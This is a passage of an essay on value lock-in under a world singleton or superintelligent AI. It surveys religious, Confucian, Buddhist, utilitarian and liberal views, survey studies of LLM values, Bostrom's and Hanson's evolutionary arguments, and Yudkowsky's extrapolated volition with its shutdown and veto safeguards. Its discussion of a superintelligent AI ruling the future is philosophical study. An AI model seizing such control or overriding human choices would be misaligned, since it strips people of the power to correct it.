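Outlooks can also spread through the AI systems that people consult about moral questions, without anyone adopting a creed. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, an AI company that trains its models partly on a written set of principles. Pourdavood asked the model 55 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, five times each and compared the answers with national averages from 90 countries.

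Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match), followed by the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th at 0.77, and Libya last at 0.28. On most questions Claude's answer lay outside the range of national averages. Any individual who gives the most extreme answer on a scale falls outside that range, which makes the result less surprising. Pourdavood had also picked questions on which countries disagree most.

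Pourdavood then rewrote the questions as requests for advice, such as one from a parent whose son had come out as gay. Each request was sent again with a line naming the writer's country, for twelve countries from Sweden to Egypt. Claude adjusted its tone but hardly changed its position.

Other models also stand apart from human populations, though not always in a humanist direction. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 survey respondents. Most models were further from their nearest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other, and many of them most resembled a group of respondents who prize stimulation, power and self-direction. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) put 101 questions to four models and found that the answers changed depending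 on whether a model answered for itself, played a person from some country, or predicted what such a person would say.

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) found that 27 models mentioned religion in only about 8% of their answers to 150 everyday ethical questions. That figure exaggerates the general pattern, because the researchers, mostly at religious universities, picked the 150 out of 343 questions for having the largest gaps between how the models answered and what 1,125 Americans expected. Leaving religion out is different from rejecting it, but it can still make an answer secular, as when someone asks what to do about past mistakes and gets advice on making lists, with no mention of repentance.

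### Revealed religion

Believers need not see permanence as a defect, because if God has told people how to live and can't be mistaken, later generations have nothing to correct. Muslims regard Muhammad as the last of the prophets, and Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that no more perfect law would succeed the Gospel in this world. Believers can also argue that humanists, who admit that people are fallible, should perhaps hesitate to make human reason the final judge of everything.

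People can believe that a revelation is permanent and still change how they interpret it. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the claim that people are free to adopt whatever religion reason leads them to think true. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom. Catholics disagree about whether the Church developed its teaching or reversed it, but a singleton that had locked in the 1864 teaching would have prevented either.

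If a singleton permanently adopted one revelation, its subjects could never publicly establish that the revelation was false, and followers of other faiths would depend on the rulers' tolerance. The argument that a revelation should be made permanent because it is true won't persuade those followers, because they deny that it is true. A Christian and a Muslim can each use the argument against the other. It shows that permanence would suit a true revelation, but not which revelation, if any, is true.

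Many believers would oppose enforcement anyway. John Locke argued in 1689 that force can make people conform outwardly but can't make them believe, and many Muslims cite the Quran's verse against compulsion in religion. A believer who trusts in providence may also doubt that God needs a world government to preserve the truth.

### Confucian and Buddhist ethics

Confucians begin with relationships, whereas Western humanists usually begin with the individual. In their view, we first learn to care about others as somebody's child, sibling or pupil, and ritual trains our feelings before we can follow an argument. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that people governed by punishments merely try to avoid them, while people led by virtue and ritual develop a sense of shame. This matters for a society meant to last, because its values would be safer if people upheld them when nobody was watching.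 Mencius also limited the obedience owed to rulers. He held that a king who outrages benevolence and justice is no longer truly a king, and that his subjects may depose him.

An outsider can accept much of this, because anyone can see that children learn morality from the people who raise them. The ranking of roles is harder to accept, and making it permanent could make it oppressive. A son who defers to his father usually becomes the head of a family himself later, but if nobody aged, he might defer forever. A permanent Confucian order would also suit neither people who want no family nor artificial minds that have no parents. In *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), the political philosopher Joseph Chan defends a milder approach, in which the state promotes particular Confucian goods without adopting the whole doctrine. Outsiders would have less to object to under this approach, and less of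 the doctrine would need to be locked in.

Buddhists have their own reasons to distrust locking in values forever. The Buddha taught that all conditioned things are impermanent and that we suffer because we cling to them. He compared even his own teaching to a raft, which a traveller has no reason to carry after crossing the river. Many Buddhists expect the teaching to disappear from the world one day and a future Buddha to rediscover it.

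Buddhists might want to preserve compassion for all sentient beings, which they taught more than two thousand years before Humanists International wrote it into a declaration. A permanent ban on killing animals would end most meat production. Rulers who tried to remove craving from human nature would go much further, and might eliminate ambition, romantic love, and some of the activities that Bostrom thinks worth keeping for their own sake. Nearly everyone can see that the case against suffering is strong, but far fewer people outside Buddhism accept that craving is its root or that the goal is release from rebirth.

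### Classical utilitarianism

Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick propose a single aim, which is to maximize total happiness minus suffering, counting everyone's equally. They don't appeal to revelation or inherited custom, and in principle their theory can settle every conflict between values. It also led Bentham to some views well ahead of his time. In the 1780s he argued that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, and he wrote privately against punishing homosexuality.

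A permanent utilitarian order might still have no place for humans. Suppose that some amount of energy could support either one human with a happiness of 10 or a thousand very simple minds with a happiness of 0.1 each. Their total happiness would be 100, so utilitarianism implies that the singleton should replace the human with the simple minds. A utilitarian singleton would preserve friendship, knowledge and humanity only as long as nothing else produced more happiness from the same resources.

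Committed utilitarians may accept this result, but most other people would treat it as evidence against the theory. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), objected that utilitarians take a way of choosing that suits one person and apply it to a whole society. A person can sensibly accept pain today for greater pleasure tomorrow, because the same person will enjoy the pleasure. But if one person suffers so that another can be happy, the sufferer gets nothing in return.

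Sidgwick also conceded that utilitarians might sometimes do more good by keeping their principle secret and teaching people a different morality. The subjects of a utilitarian singleton might therefore never learn its goal, so they could hardly argue against it.

### Rawls's attempt to avoid choosing

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked how people with deeply different religions and philosophies could live together justly for generations. He thought such differences are the normal result of free thought, because evidence is complex, concepts are vague, and people's experiences lead them to weigh the same considerations differently. He concluded that a whole society could keep sharing one religion or philosophy only if the state used oppressive power to maintain it. Rawls applied this to secular philosophies too, including liberal ones such as Kant's and Mill's.

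Rawls proposed that people agree on political principles and leave the deeper questions open. These principles include equal basic liberties, fair opportunities, and enough resources for everyone to make use of their freedom. A Catholic might support religious liberty because faith must be free, a Kantian because people should govern their own lives, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Rawls called this agreement for different reasons an overlapping consensus. He contrasted it with a truce, which each side keeps only while it is too weak to win.

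Under a singleton, no rival can resist the ruling power, so a truce gives that power no reason to respect anyone's liberty. Liberty would last only if the ruling power, and whoever inherited control of it, valued the principles for their own sake. Rawls did not want a world government. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he followed Kant in expecting it to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife.

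A permanent liberal order of this kind would exclude theocracy and any utilitarian scheme that sacrificed some people's basic liberties for greater total welfare. It would still require a choice of values, though a narrower one than humanism requires. Rawls sought agreement only among "reasonable" doctrines, roughly those whose followers will offer fair terms to people who disagree. Someone who thinks the state must save souls, even by force, falls outside this consensus, and Rawls's argument gives that person little reason to join. The argument should appeal more to believers whose faith teaches toleration. Rawls's principles don't fill humanism's gap on animals either, because he designed them for citizens who cooperate as equals.

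He also wanted some details of the principles to stay open to change. In a 1997 essay he rejected settling public reasoning permanently on one favoured conception of justice, because new groups and problems would lead to claims that earlier citizens had not considered.

### Berlin's objection to any final ranking

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin doubted that anyone could find the right creed, even with unlimited time. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he attacked the assumption that all genuine values fit together in one harmonious system. Liberty conflicts with equality, since freedom for the strong can ruin the weak. Justice conflicts with mercy, and spontaneity with planning. We have no common measure for deciding how much of one value is worth how much of another. On this view, a perfect society, in which nobody has to give up anything of value, is incoherent as well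 as unattainable.

Berlin thought that people can recognise one another's values across great distances of time and culture, and that some acts are wrong by almost any human standard, so he was not a relativist. A judge who rightly shows mercy may still have failed to give a victim justice, and Berlin took the sense of loss in such cases as evidence that both values are real. A singleton that enforced one complete ranking of values for ever would impose the same losses on all future people, including those who would reasonably have chosen differently.

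He also thought that belief in a final harmony is dangerous. If people are convinced they can make humanity happy forever, almost any sacrifice will seem justified. The danger is greater when the promised future is millions of years long.

A utilitarian would reply that happiness is the common measure, and a religious believer would reply that the values are in harmony in God, even if we can't see how. Berlin's examples don't refute either view, since we may feel a loss only because we haven't yet understood the correct ranking. But anyone who wants to lock in a ranking now has to produce it, and it isn't enough that a correct one might exist.

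Pluralism supports liberalism less directly than some of Berlin's readers assume. The philosopher John Gray argued in his 1995 book on Berlin that if liberty is one value among many, some societies may reasonably put tradition or solidarity first. Berlin acknowledged in a later interview that pluralism doesn't logically entail liberalism. A pluralist could accept permanent protection against slavery or torture, or want to divide the world among communities that rank values differently. Someone would still have to decide whether people could leave the community they were born into. A pluralist who gave everyone that right would be putting individual liberty ahead of some communities' traditions.

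## Bostrom's case for a singleton that protects valued kinds of agent

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004, in draft by May 2001), Bostrom argues that people who fix no values because they can't agree on which deserve to last could lose everything they care about. If agents compete freely for long enough, those who spend time on love, art or play may lose out to those who don't, even though nobody chose that result. He concludes that if evolution is heading in that direction, only a singleton can change its course.

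Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that we can trust evolution to go on producing good things because it has already produced minds, language and reason, and more recently long lives and great wealth. He replies that this record may be luck. Suppose life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it arose before anyone there could think about its history. Observers on the remaining planets would look back on an unbroken run of success, just as we do, so we can infer little about the odds from our own record. And even if progress was nearly inevitable until now, the conditions that produced it could change.

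### Two bad futures without a catastrophe

In the first scenario, the "mindless outsourcers", people copy their minds onto computers. Engineers later learn to split these uploads into modules for arithmetic, language or planning, and to connect modules from different minds. An upload then doesn't need to be good at arithmetic, because it can rent a better module to do its accounts. It may go on to outsource language and eventually the decisions about its own life. Some uploads prefer to do things for themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, but more efficient competitors gradually displace them.

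The systems that remain may be cleverer than anything alive today without feeling anything. Bostrom objects that nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. He doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious mind matters equally whether it runs on neurons or silicon. He grants that modules might work well only in bundles about the size of a human mind, but sees no reason to count on it.

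In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive work, "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, friendship and sport disappear because they no longer help anyone multiply. Bostrom calls agents that keep both consciousness and these interests eudaemonic. They compete with fitness-maximizing agents, which have whatever traits spread fastest.

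People in rich countries have more leisure than their ancestors did, but Bostrom thinks this may be temporary, so these futures may be less remote than they seem. Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Our desires evolved for a different environment, and hardly any man donates to sperm banks at every opportunity, as one who wanted as many descendants as possible would. Uploads could copy themselves as fully formed adults and might double in number within days. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light in every direction couldn't gain resources fast enough to keep up. Unless something limited copying, income per head would fall until the uploads could barely afford to make more copies.

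Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as displays of fitness like the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Many such displays exist to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need. Auditors might inspect a mind directly instead of relying on displays, much as lenders today check bank statements and ignore expensive watches. Some displays also have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

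### Why prevention fails

Eudaemonic agents could try to stop fitness-maximizers from ever appearing. Copying errors are easy to prevent, because an upload can check that a copy is identical before running it. But agents also change as they learn, enhance themselves, exchange modules and pick up new ideas, and nobody can predict all the results. A society could rule out such surprises only by banning experiment and reorganisation altogether, and Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself.

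Preventing new cases would not be enough either. Some people alive today would gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure if it helped them to spread. Their copies would come to dominate unless these people were removed from the population, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to do that. He concludes that society has to change which traits evolution selects for. Every society's laws and customs already affect, unintentionally, who prospers and has descendants, and he proposes using that influence deliberately.

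### An illustration with growth rates

The following numbers are invented. Eudaemonic agents own 99% of the world's wealth, and their holdings grow by 2% a year after they have paid for their pleasures. Their rivals own 1%, which grows by 3%. Each year the ratio between the two fortunes, which starts at 99, shrinks by a factor of 1.03/1.02. They are equal after t years, where:

(1.03/1.02)^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02) ≈ 471

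After another 471 years the rivals own 99%. If uploads grew by 2% and 3% a day, the first crossing would take 471 days.

In year 471 the eudaemonic agents are still about 11,000 times richer than when they started. Bostrom therefore distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted. Agents may lose their resources and die out, or they may survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. He doubts that a shrinking minority could protect its property forever. Even if it could, he would consider the outcome a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives.

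A yearly tax of about 0.97% on the rivals' wealth, roughly a third of what they gain each year, would cut their growth to 2% and hold the shares at 99 to 1. If the government waited until the two groups were equally rich and then gave the proceeds to the eudaemonic agents, half that rate would keep them equal, since both groups would then grow by 2.5%.

Suppose two countries start equally rich, each with the same 99 to 1 mix, and only one levies the 0.97% tax. It spends the money on festivals, which add nothing to growth, so it grows by 2% a year indefinitely. The other country's growth accelerates as its fast-growing agents become a larger part of its economy. After 471 years it is nearly twice as rich as the taxing country, and after 942 years it is 99 times as rich. The taxing country is still 99% eudaemonic, but it now has only 1% of the two countries' combined wealth.

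This is why Bostrom thinks a local policy would fail. A country that protects its agents from selection still faces selection among countries, and its government may foresee being overtaken and drop the tax long before that happens. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can be less productive than it might be without being overtaken.

Bostrom considers one way eudaemonic agents might survive without planning for a singleton. In a general war over resources, each side would need allies, and advanced minds might be able to bind themselves to an alliance permanently. Some eudaemonic agents could strike good bargains with the side that went on to win. But the victorious alliance would enforce basic laws for all its members, which would make it a kind of singleton, and Bostrom would rather create one without the war.

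### The instruments

People who value eudaemonic life could just pay for it themselves, as they pay for holidays now. Bostrom gives three reasons why this might not be enough. Powerful rivals might seize their property or get governments to pass unfair laws, and would in any case claim the unowned resources of space. Some eudaemonic agents, or their offspring, might lose their interest in such a life. And a million people might all want it to exist in the distant future, but each would see that one contribution makes almost no difference and would spend the money on something else. He therefore proposes that the singleton step in, and he names several instruments:

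| Instrument | Effect on the disfavoured agents |
|---|---|
| Tax on outsourcing | They carry on but grow more slowly |
| Subsidies for eudaemonic minds and activities | They lose ground, and pay as well if the money comes from them |
| Limits on ownership | They can work but can't accumulate enough to crowd others out |
| Enforcement of property rights | They keep what they have but can't rob eudaemonic agents |
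| Ban on outsourcing | They have to give up the practice that made them efficient |
| Ban on creating some types, such as agents hostile to humans | They never exist |

Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a general ban on outsourcing, because a tax would let outsourcing continue where it is most useful. He also doesn't want to eliminate every non-eudaemonic agent, because unconscious robots that owned property might enlarge the economy so much that eudaemonic agents ended up with more in total, despite a smaller share.

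Bostrom's list of measures covers both conscious and unconscious agents, but how harsh the measures are depends on whether the disfavoured agents can feel. Taxing an unconscious bundle of modules wrongs nobody. The overworked agents in the second scenario are conscious, though, and limiting what they may own would make them something like a lower caste.

### What counts as eudaemonic

We could measure which agents spread fastest, but deciding which ones deserve protection requires a value judgment. Bostrom's examples of worthwhile activities include dancing, philosophy, sex, parenting, food and scientific discovery, but classical utilitarians, Confucians and Buddhists would each want a different list. The singleton can't write its tax code until someone has decided what deserves to persist, and there is a separate dispute over who would have the standing to decide.

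Even officials who agreed on the list would find individual cases hard to judge. A nun may work and pray from dawn until night, and a programmer may love her job and have no hobbies. An upload might outsource its arithmetic but write its own poems. Evolution would also favour whatever the officials measured. If they counted hours of dancing, the most successful agents might be those that danced using few resources and felt nothing. Inspecting minds directly would help only if the inspectors could recognise consciousness, and there is no agreed test for it.

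A mistake in the code could also become hard to notice. The code would determine which agents multiplied, so the population would gradually fill with the types it favoured, who would probably approve of the code. Carlsmith's dictator gets approval in much the same way, by filling the future with contented copies of himself.

The first scenario requires a much less controversial judgement than the second. Nearly all humanists, Christians, Confucians and utilitarians can agree that a universe with nobody conscious in it would be a terrible loss. A singleton could protect consciousness and leave everything else open, but it would then have to permit a future of conscious drudgery. Even this minimal policy has opponents. In *Earth a Status Report*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson mentions anti-natalists, who think life's pains outweigh its pleasures and want life on Earth to end.

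Hanson is grateful to be alive and accepts that evolution will keep changing his descendants, "including as needed their values". Bostrom warns against assuming that fitter agents are worthier, since a plague that killed every mammal would be fitter than the mammals. But Hanson's attitude doesn't require that assumption. Selection shaped our own values too, and few of us wish someone had stopped it a hundred thousand years ago. This argument is convincing for gradual changes in what conscious beings enjoy, but much less so if the process ends with beings that enjoy nothing.

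### What a singleton could prevent and what it could ruin

In his 2005 note, Bostrom lists four things that a good singleton could prevent: arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, extreme inequality, and the kind of evolution described above. A group with a decisive technological lead might become a singleton itself, but he argues that a singleton created beforehand could limit inequality by sharing out the benefits more fairly than that group would.

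In the same note, Bostrom concedes that a singleton carries serious dangers. If one state goes bad, its people may emigrate, rivals may overtake or invade it, better technology may arrive from abroad, and reformers may take more successful societies as a model. None of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton, because "all the eggs are in one basket". A singleton might also add a costly layer of bureaucracy. An attempt to create one by force could start a war, although Bostrom notes that trying to prevent one can also be dangerous.

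In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that stagnation might even make the regime safer, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to apply than avoiding only the changes that threaten it. Assadi also cites Hanson's worry that a world government without competitors would slowly decay, as firms and software systems tend to.

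Competition weeds out ruinous economic systems, but on Bostrom's argument it may also weed out leisure, and the two effects are hard to separate. A singleton that prevented competition to protect leisure would lose a check on ruinous systems. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies within its borders. They would have to compete enough to expose one another's failures, but not so much that the most single-minded of them took over. He gives no rule for finding that balance.

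### Hanson's race to colonise space

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) presents a mathematical model of what might happen in space without a singleton. Colonists send out "seeds", which settle at "oases" such as stars, use the resources there to grow, and launch more seeds. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first gets it, because nobody can enforce property rights there beforehand. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that colonists vary enough in their behaviour for selection to work on them.

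Suppose a colony launches N seeds and one in every A survives the journey. The colony then founds G = N/A new colonies on average. Let x be the distance between successive colonies and T the time between successive landings. The lineages at the very front are those that maximize the speed x/T while keeping G at 1 or more.

Hanson deduces that G must equal 1 at a stable frontier. If a colony launched 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survived, it would found two colonies. Its descendants could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still replace themselves, so they would overtake other lineages. Lineages keep launching earlier with fewer seeds until only one seed per colony survives. Colonists must sacrifice anything else they might want from an oasis for speed. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns up the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

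Hanson revised the picture in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008). Colonies might leave a few settlers behind, and the race would select only weakly against this because it takes very few resources. Conquering a developed oasis would use more resources than it gained, so the first settlers could hold theirs indefinitely. Regions far behind the frontier might then be full of life, whose character would depend on whatever habits the frontier colonists happened to have. This is less bleak than a burnt-out galaxy, but it gives no reason to expect the settlers to be eudaemonic. Hanson claimed only a 5% or greater chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

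The model also implies a deadline for anyone who wants to control the race. While the home system is still growing and innovating, it can send faster and better-equipped ships after colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows, the frontier moves out of reach. Bostrom regards enforcement over such distances as a technical problem. A singleton could give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and pass that desire on to any offspring. It could delay colonisation until it knew how to do this reliably, but it would have to be in control before the first independent colonists left.

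### Races that nobody wants, and rivals who like racing

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, separates two problems that are easy to confuse. In some races, every party would prefer to slow down, so all would gain from an agreement. In other cases, one party wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like". The other parties have nothing to offer someone with these values in return for restraint.

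Agents with good values may not need protection from most other competitors. Carlsmith describes the "strategy-stealing assumption", which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness can gather resources in the same way as a machine that wants to fill it with paperclips, and they need to differ only in how they finally use those resources. The instructions a probe carries for making happiness might weigh almost nothing. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years.

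This undermines a premise of Bostrom's argument. In the illustration above, the eudaemonic agents grew more slowly because they paid for their pleasures every year. They could have grown as fast as their rivals by saving that money and hiring unconscious machines to do the work. But they would have had to live like their rivals until the competition ended, and to be sure they would still care about pleasure by then.

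A locust would still have an advantage if it could gain slightly more speed by burning a whole galaxy, because nobody who wanted to use the galaxy would do that. Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps for a locust's rivals, such as a refusal to lie or cheat, the need to protect frail humans, and the time careful agents spend on reflection. How much this matters depends partly on whether defenders have the advantage in space, which he says he doesn't know. An EA Forum commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that ignoring locusts altogether would lose about 20% of the future's expected value.

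A singleton could end a race that nobody wants without deciding whose values are better. To stop locusts, however, it would have to overrule agents who object, and it would need a reason to think their way of life is worth less.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi asks whether humanity will choose its future, and defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future might be good or bad, so the definition avoids the dispute over what counts as eudaemonic. Assadi's main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

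People today keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as strict limits on nuclear power. Assadi suggests that technology may be changing too fast for selection to eliminate these practices. If progress slows, the most competitive institutions will have time to spread.

Assadi finds three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government might ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Strong cooperation among independent powers might do the same. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, for example, prevented overfishing in the 1970s by drawing lots for fishing spots, rotating through them daily and policing the system themselves. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that communities could safely ignore their competitors, as the Andaman Islanders could before ships reached them.

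If none of the three holds, Assadi thinks it is hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future. The chance of such a future is then at least the chance that all three fail, which is the chance that there is no world government, times the chance that cooperation also fails, times the chance that defence also gives no protection. Someone who puts each of these at 50% should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. Getting that minimum below 1% would require putting each at about 20%. These figures leave out the possibility that humanity dies out first.

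Bostrom's claim that only a singleton can protect valued kinds of agent partly holds up under this analysis. He counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so sufficiently strong and lasting cooperation would qualify. Strong defence is an exception, because it could let many separate communities live as they liked. But it would protect only what they already held, and faster colonists could still claim the rest of space.

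World government may not be enough either. Assadi points out that one that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a small part of the time Earth can support life. Its leaders would also need to know a great deal about the long-run effects of their decisions. And if competition has shaped history as strongly as this worry assumes, people who try to stop it now should expect to have little effect.

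## Fixing a procedure instead of a creed: extrapolated volition and the moral parliament

Bostrom's singleton can't protect valued kinds of life until someone decides which kinds deserve protection, and a mistake might last for millions of years. Some writers have therefore proposed fixing a method for working out what to value and leaving the values open. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. The founders would describe a condition that good values must meet, and a superintelligent machine, which reasons better than they do, would work out which values meet it.

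Bostrom's main reason for fixing a procedure instead of a creed is that people are so often wrong about ethics. In a survey of professional philosophers, 26% favoured theories based on duties and rules, 24% theories based on consequences, and 18% theories based on character. No theory had a majority, so most philosophers must be wrong. Earlier generations were also confident in their ethics, yet sixteenth-century Parisians burned cats for entertainment.

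Even founders who picked the right theory could get the details wrong. Suppose only pleasure and pain matter. The founders would still have to decide whether two exact copies of a happy brain contain twice as much pleasure as one, and whether pleasures can cancel out pains. If they had to settle ten such questions and had a 90% chance of being right on each, they would have a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

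Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on a website about AI alignment, describes ancient Greeks who have a powerful AI and realise that their moral views may be mistaken. They couldn't avoid the problem by telling the AI to do whatever is right, because they would first have to turn "right" into a question that a machine can compute.

### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

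The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), published ten years before Bostrom's book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what was then the Singularity Institute. He suggested that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and were closer to the people they wish to be. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

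The machine would start from the wishes of everyone alive, and the programmers' wishes would count no more than anyone else's. Chimpanzees would have no vote at first, but the people who did could decide to admit them later. The machine would model people's minds and predict what they would want after four changes:

- They "knew more", as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes.
- They "thought faster", which for Yudkowsky includes thinking more intelligently. After another week's thought, someone might drop a clumsy plan for a simple one.
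- They "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. The machine would disregard the decision, because the man Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it.
- They "had grown up farther together". People change by living and arguing with one another, so the machine shouldn't predict what each would become alone in a padded cell.

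People could also exclude some of their own desires from the calculation. For example, an alcoholic might want the machine to ignore his craving for drink.

Yudkowsky names three things that should make the machine more cautious about a prediction. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone is equally likely to end up wanting either of two things. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might need years of education to accept another conclusion, and might never understand a third.

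Wishes cohere when many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The machine needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to make anyone fill their life with them.

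Where people's wishes diverge, the machine leaves the matter for them to decide. If their wishes are too chaotic to predict, it calls a programmer or shuts down safely. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and forbids the machine to force an answer. But he expects a good deal of agreement, partly because many disputes rest on factual mistakes and partly because hatreds cancel out. The wishes of Indians who hate Pakistan and Pakistanis who hate India offset each other, whereas those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, reinforce each other.

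The procedure need not last. Yudkowsky calls it an "initial dynamic", which replaces itself with whatever humanity's extrapolated volition prefers, such as a legislature, a few background rules, or nothing at all. The replacement could lock in values. Yudkowsky guesses that it would include a bill of rights that binds every later system, even if people change their minds. The wishes of people alive at the start would then govern the distant future, and Jefferson thought no generation had a right to arrange that.

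### Why the programmers shouldn't write down their own morality

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for not programming the machine with a fixed set of good principles. Our descendants may regard some ordinary practice of ours as we regard slavery, and a fixed code would preserve it. Human beings also have hundreds of motives, and a short list would leave some out. A machine that followed ten commandments, for example, might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. Finally, programmers are "ordinary shmucks" with no special right to decide for everyone else.

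To test this last point, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers careful enough to fear their own mistakes. He would advise them to extrapolate everyone's wishes rather than write their creed into the machine. They would give him the same advice, since they couldn't persuade him to count only Muslims. Each side can therefore follow the advice it would give the other, and has less reason to fight over who builds the machine.

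He refuses even to add a bill of rights himself, because he thinks that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He admits that this leaves a serious danger. If only 20% of people turned out to care about fairness, the other 80% might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious minds and torture them. The rule would harm none of the voters, apart from offending the 20%.

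A possible safeguard is a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop the machine. But an American from 1800 who was shown the America of 2000 might have vetoed it out of disgust at interracial marriage, so the veto could block moral progress as well as disasters. Yudkowsky would let the programmers switch the machine off but not steer it. They might try a second or third version if the first failed, but if they tried sixteen, they would in effect be choosing the result.

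A libertarian might prefer a machine that carries out each person's extrapolated wishes and never lets a majority overrule anyone. Yudkowsky replies that people could move from a collective system to an individual one, but not back, because an individual system has no way to change its rules. An individual system would also have to extrapolate a six-month-old's mind as it stands, and nothing in that mind specifies that it should grow into an adult human.

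All of this assumes that the programmers can make a superintelligence follow such a complicated instruction. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the proposal only to people who are extremely confident that they can.

### Doing what is right, or what is permissible

Extrapolated volition might turn out to be cruel, so Bostrom considers telling the machine to do what is morally right and to use its superior intelligence to find out what that is. Under this "moral rightness" proposal, no one has to choose whose wishes count or how much agreement is enough. But what is right may not be good for us. If classical utilitarianism is true, the machine might fill every galaxy it can reach with whatever produces the most pleasure and, like a utilitarian singleton, leave no place for humans. A Forethought essay considers the related worry that AIs might discover moral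 truths too strange to satisfy any current human values.

Bostrom's second proposal, "moral permissibility", is less demanding. The machine rules out every action that is morally wrong and then does whatever humanity's extrapolated volition prefers among the rest. This leaves plenty of room for human wishes if morality consists of a few prohibitions, but almost none if, as classical utilitarians think, only the best available action is ever permissible.

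Bostrom says he would rather keep the Milky Way for humans and animals and give the other hundred billion galaxies to pleasure. He thinks this is compatible with caring a great deal about morality. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagrees because the choice affects only the Milky Way, where it might mean 10^24 thriving beings in place of 10^45 even happier ones. He compares Bostrom's reasoning to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive, though he admits he shares the preference. A commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), a reading-group post on the forum LessWrong, answered that people who had given morality over 99.9% of the universe would hardly be monsters for keeping one galaxy, especially if they were still unsure which morality was true. Uncertainty is a good reason to hedge, but that reason would no longer apply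 if the machine had established that utilitarianism was correct.

Both proposals have a problem if there are no moral truths. No action would qualify for a machine told to do only what is right. A machine told to avoid what is wrong would have no forbidden actions, so without further instructions it would follow extrapolated volition, including any cruelty that the moral test was supposed to exclude. Bostrom therefore proposes that the first machine switch to extrapolated volition or shut down, and that the second shut down. Haggstrom, who suspects that no objective morality exists, also suggests a shutdown or some harmless default.

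Someone still has to decide how sure the machine must be that there is no moral truth before it acts as if there is none. If it is 60% sure, shutting down might give up a 40% chance of doing what is right. Shutting down may also be unsafe, because a less cautious group could build the next machine. And if right and wrong exist but depend on people's attitudes, as non-objectivists think, the founders have to decide whose attitudes count, which the moral rightness proposal was meant to avoid.

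### The moral parliament

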